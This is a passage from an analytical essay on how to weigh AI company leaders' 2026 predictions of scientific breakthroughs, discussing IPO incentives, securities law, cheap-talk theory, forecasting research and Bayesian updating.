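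Anyone deciding in December 2026 how to interpret the predictions already knows about the September and November proofs, and will find it easy to believe that Altman meant something like that. The forecasters on the institute's panel, by contrast, could see the rules when they answered.

The predictions that survive are the ones somebody thought worth repeating. Suppose leaders call 40 predictions likely and 27 come true, which is the right proportion. If journalists and critics remember all 13 failures but only the 7 most spectacular successes, 65% of the remembered predictions will be failures, twice the true rate of 32.5%. A company that publicises only its successes creates the opposite error, and nobody has a complete list of predictions with which to correct either one.

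## Allowing for the speakers' incentives

Very few of these predictions have been settled so far, so when judging a new one it also helps to consider what the speaker gains by making it. Incentives can affect what leaders predict, how vaguely they word it and when they say it, and can encourage either exaggeration or caution. They also affect which results a company publishes, and sometimes whether a prediction comes true, because the company can spend money to make it happen.

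### What companies gain from optimism

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026). In June both companies filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom*, and SpaceX held its IPO in June. Anthropic held its IPO on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion and ending its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

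Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, so a forecast that raised the price by just 1% would have brought the company another $790 million or so. The founders also stood to gain personally. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of the seven planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million at the final price. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually, but people can want money for charity as much as for themselves.

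Anthropic also needs to grow, which gives it good reason to tell investors about a market as large as medicine. It has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. About half of that is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Its products are also becoming easier to replace. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that the price of a given amount of AI text processing, at the same level of performance, has fallen 97% since the end of 2024.

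OpenAI may earn money directly from discoveries. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote that as AI moves into drug discovery and other research, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". On the company's podcast, she imagined OpenAI licensing its technology to a drug developer: "The drug takes off, and we get a licensed portion of all its sales" (quoted in *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*). Some people took her to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of its users' discoveries. Kevin Weil replied that she was referring to partnerships with large organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

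Predictions of discoveries also help OpenAI justify its prices. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) points out that OpenAI benefits if customers judge AI by results instead of price, because its models are among the most expensive.

Anthropic has gone further into biology by starting its own drug programmes and buying Coefficient Bio. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) describes the purchase as part of Anthropic's expansion into new industries. When Amodei predicts that AI will cure diseases, he is therefore also promoting a business that his company has entered.

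The companies also compete for staff. Christopher, in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*, describes top researchers who demand multimillion-dollar offers. Someone who believes AI is about to transform mathematics has another reason to join one of these companies. Warnings can also attract recruits. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's disputes with the White House improved its standing with the engineers it wanted to hire.

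Optimistic forecasts are also useful in politics, even to companies that want different policies. OpenAI followed its November 2025 forecast with a call for minimal additional regulation of most developers, and Anthropic used its forecast of powerful AI to argue for tighter export controls. Both arguments depend on officials believing that AI will soon matter a great deal.

### Predictions that come just before a share sale

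Several announcements in 2026 came close to important financial dates.

| Financial event | Prediction or result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June: OpenAI files confidentially for an IPO | 20 May: OpenAI announces its disproof of the unit distance conjecture | 19 days before |
| 26 October: Anthropic's prospectus becomes public | 26 October: OpenAI announces three scientific results | Same day |
| 19 November: Anthropic's shares begin trading | 10 November: Amodei predicts that four kinds of illness will be "relics of the past" | 9 days before |
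| Same event | 20 November: Alpöge announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 1 day after |

Such coincidences are weak evidence that anyone planned the timing. Suppose a company has six funding rounds, filings or product launches a year, and a critic is suspicious of any statement made up to three weeks before or after one. If these six-week periods don't overlap, they cover 36 of the year's 52 weeks, so about 69% of statements made on random dates would look suspicious.

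Comparing the same person's statements under stronger and weaker incentives is more informative. Amodei used the phrase "relics of the past" in a video for investors, two weeks after doubts about Anthropic's value had grown. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some current and prospective investors had cut their estimates of that value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. On 19 November, the day after Anthropic set its IPO price, Amodei said only that AI "could" compress a century of progress into a decade.

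The change fits the theory that the share sale encouraged him to exaggerate. But one pair of statements can't establish that, and he had made a claim nearly as bold in August. And a high share price still mattered on 19 November, because employees could sell 10% of their holdings that day.

### What companies publish and what they pay for

In TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, Altman says "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". He was talking about successes, and OpenAI still hasn't published its model's failed attempts.

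In medicine, companies have an incentive to delay announcing discoveries. A proof of a famous theorem brings publicity but has little commercial value, so a company loses little by publishing it. A promising drug molecule could be worth billions, and the company that finds it will usually want to apply for a patent before telling competitors. A lack of announcements is therefore weaker evidence that AI has found nothing in medicine than it would be in mathematics. Friar's plan for sharing in the value of discoveries would give OpenAI more reason to keep drug discoveries private.

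Companies can also pay to make their own predictions come true. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour about competitors, and Altman said, "We were curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios. The tokens would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices. A 0.001% rise in OpenAI's March valuation would have been worth $8.5 million to its shareholders, so the effort made commercial sense even if it influenced investors only slightly.

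Forecasts can have the same effect more slowly. They attract investment, which pays for computing power that improves the models. Friar says that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and that revenue grew at about the same rate.

A prediction is more likely to come true if the speaker can pay for the result, but one that comes true this way is poor evidence of the speaker's foresight on other subjects. Spending should help predictions about mathematics much more than predictions about medicine, because a company can run 10,000 agents on a theorem for four days, but no amount of money will show within four days whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's.

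### Reasons for caution

Exaggeration can damage a company's reputation. After Weil's post about ten Erdős problems, Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was looking "ever fuzzier". Anthropic considers its chief executive's reputation valuable enough to list among the risks to its business, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. (The S-1 is the form a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, before first selling shares to the public.)

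Impressive claims can also alarm governments. A system that can design medicines may be able to help design biological weapons, so officials who believe a company's claims about medicine are likely to worry about weapons too. Anthropic warns investors that its public positions on AI could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*. Regulatory action is a real risk for the company, since the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 over fears that users could get around its safeguards.

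The law is a further reason for caution, though it treats forecasts differently from other statements. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts about their products or finances. A company is protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor suing can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The SEC can still take action over such statements.

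The Act doesn't protect statements made in connection with an IPO or statements by companies that don't yet file regular reports with the SEC, so it almost certainly doesn't cover Amodei's investor video. Now that Anthropic's shares are trading, the company can use this protection for later forecasts, but OpenAI can't use it until it starts filing those reports.

Investors can also sue over a seriously misleading statement in an IPO prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague optimism, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. So the law gives leaders a reason to say "I think" and avoid details, which makes their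 predictions harder to score.

Other rules limit publicity before a sale. In its notice of its confidential filing on 1 June, Anthropic said little more than that it had submitted a draft, and cited the SEC rule under which it was publishing the notice. These rules evidently allowed general predictions about technology, because in August Amodei posted his forecast about curing most disease.

Anthropic's prospectus is much more cautious than the company's leader. Its passage on cures gives no date. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that the enzyme system Claude found "might have the potential to be developed into" a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". Those three hedges show how little the company was willing to promise in a document that investors could sue it over. They don't necessarily show that Anthropic's scientists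 doubt the result, since lawyers would want the hedges anyway.

Readers disagree about which way the prospectus leans. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps "the wildest" ever seen from a company going public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both descriptions are reasonable. Listing a risk helps protect a company from lawsuits, so the 88 risk factors show what Anthropic's lawyers thought prudent to mention, not how likely the company thinks each one is.

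### Why biased speakers are vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, sets out a theory of what people can learn from a speaker who wants to influence them. It concerns what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check.

Suppose a leader knows how close AI is to making major discoveries, on a scale from 0 (far away) to 1 (about to happen), and listeners initially consider every value equally likely. Listeners want to estimate the value accurately. The leader wants their estimate to be too high by an amount b, and the listeners know this.

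The leader can't credibly report the exact value. If listeners believed such reports, a leader who knew the value was 0.3 would say 0.3 + b. Listeners would then learn to subtract b, and the leader would add more. Crawford and Sobel showed that the leader can convey only which of several ranges contains the value, and that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it.

If b is 0.1, there can be at most two ranges, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. The leader can say "not soon" or "soon", and listeners will estimate 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A leader who knows the value is 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so the two messages divide at 0.3. If b is 0.02, there can be five ranges, with widths of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. If b is 0.25 or more, listeners learn nothing.

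Under the theory, a speaker who wants to sound optimistic should therefore be vaguest about good news and most precise about bad news. Altman fits this pattern. He firmly ruled out giving GPT-6 to scientific laboratories before 2026, which was disappointing, but spoke of "extraordinary things" without describing them or offering a test.

Unlike the leader in the theory, real leaders speak repeatedly, and people can eventually check some of what they say. They also address several audiences. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a second listener can make a speaker more honest, for instance if a claim that pleases investors would alarm regulators. Statements made to everyone may therefore deserve more trust than those aimed at one group. OpenAI promised far more for 2026 in its letter to the White House than it had in its public post.

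### How well company managers forecast

Researchers have studied managers' financial forecasts much more than their predictions about science. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked finance executives for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. The executives had no obvious reason to mislead the researchers, so people in such jobs can be badly overconfident even without an incentive to be.

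Incentives can make forecasts worse. Rogers and Stocken, in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2005), found that managers were more willing to slant their earnings forecasts when investors would have trouble detecting the slant. Lang and Lundholm, in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000), found that companies greatly increased their disclosures in the six months before selling shares. When companies announced the sale, share prices fell more for those that had increased disclosure the most. Lang and Lundholm suggested that some companies had been hyping their shares.

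But managers sometimes aim low. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) describes how stock analysts' earnings forecasts often start too high and fall until the company can beat them. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers were about to sell shares. OpenAI's predictions for 2026 also became more modest between spring and November 2025. The company may have been lowering expectations so that it could exceed them, or the change may reflect more careful wording in its official post.

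Earnings forecasts are easier to check than predictions of discoveries, because the company publishes its profits within months and auditors examine its annual accounts. If managers slant even these forecasts, Rogers and Stocken's finding suggests that predictions with no agreed test are likely to be less reliable.

### What insiders know

Leaders can fairly reply that they see models outsiders can't use, so their optimism may reflect what they know rather than what they want. OpenAI described the internal model that solved Navier–Stokes as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Someone who had watched that model work would have been right to ignore a sceptic who had tried only public chatbots.

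The events of 2026 support part of this argument. It would have been badly wrong to dismiss the leaders' predictions about mathematics as marketing. Hassabis based his claim to be close to solving a Millennium problem on knowledge of his own company's project, and the superforecaster Dan Mayland had good reason to take it seriously.

However, insiders didn't know what their next models would do. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than two weeks after it began training the model, so its staff had little time to learn from the model, and the result seems to have surprised them.

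Hassabis also had full access to inside information about Isomorphic Labs, but its first clinical trial still did not begin by the date he gave. Musk runs the company that makes Grok, but as of early December 2026 Grok had made no widely known discovery of the kind he predicted.

These cases suggest that inside information is most useful for predictions about existing systems over a few months, such as Altman's statement about GPT-6. Amodei can learn much less from an unreleased model about how common heart disease will be in 2036, because that depends on trials nobody has started.

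The leaders' predictions about mathematics may also have succeeded partly because the leaders are optimistic by temperament. People who always predict rapid progress will look well informed in a year of rapid progress. To tell knowledge from optimism, a scorer would need the same person's predictions that something would not happen, and the leaders make few of these.

### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

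Bayes' theorem shows how to combine a prediction with what a reader already believed. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real leader. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a major discovery is near. A leader then says that it is. This leader would make the statement with probability 0.9 if the discovery were near and 0.6 if it weren't, because optimism helps the company either way. The reader's new probability should be

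(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

A more careful leader would make the statement with probability 0.5 if the discovery were near and 0.05 if it weren't. The same sentence from this person should raise the reader's probability to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 81%

A leader's statement is stronger evidence the more likely they are to make it when it is true than when it is false. The first leader is 1.5 times as likely to make it when it is true, and the second is 10 times as likely. Even if a leader has inside information and knows exactly how close a discovery is, listeners learn nothing from the statement if the leader would have made it regardless.

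A reader would learn more if the enthusiast stayed silent than if they made the optimistic statement. If the first leader had a chance to make the statement and didn't, the reader's probability should fall from 30% to about 10%.

If three leaders like the first one made the statement independently, the probability would rise to 59%, but it should stay much closer to 39% if all three are responding to the same investors or copying one another.

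### Signs that a prediction deserves more weight

A prediction is more believable if the speaker would lose something by being wrong. Friar's licensing idea could provide a test. Suppose a drug company offers OpenAI either $10 million now or 2% of sales from any drug it helps to discover. If both sides expect a successful drug to earn $5 billion, the 2% would be worth $100 million if a drug succeeded. Ignoring the long wait for the money, OpenAI should choose the 2% only if it thinks the chance of success is above 10%. Taking the $10 million would suggest that OpenAI has doubts that it might not mention in its public forecasts.

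Admissions that hurt the speaker also deserve more weight. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", though legal caution makes this weaker evidence than the same statement in an interview. OpenAI provided a better example when it published how often humans intervened in its agents' work, because the rate weakened the company's claim to have built an automated research intern.

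It also helps if the speaker names a test that the prediction could fail. In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (2003), Hutton, Miller and Skinner found that share prices responded to managers' bad news with or without supporting details, but responded to good news only when managers added statements that investors could later verify. Among the AI leaders, Hassabis comes closest to this with his general relativity experiment, although he didn't say when a system would pass it.

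Finally, someone outside the company should judge whether the prediction came true, using rules agreed in advance. Altman expects AI to find a treatment candidate for a major disease within a couple of years. He could name the disease, say what evidence would qualify a molecule as a candidate, and ask a panel of independent drug developers to publish its verdict in autumn 2028.
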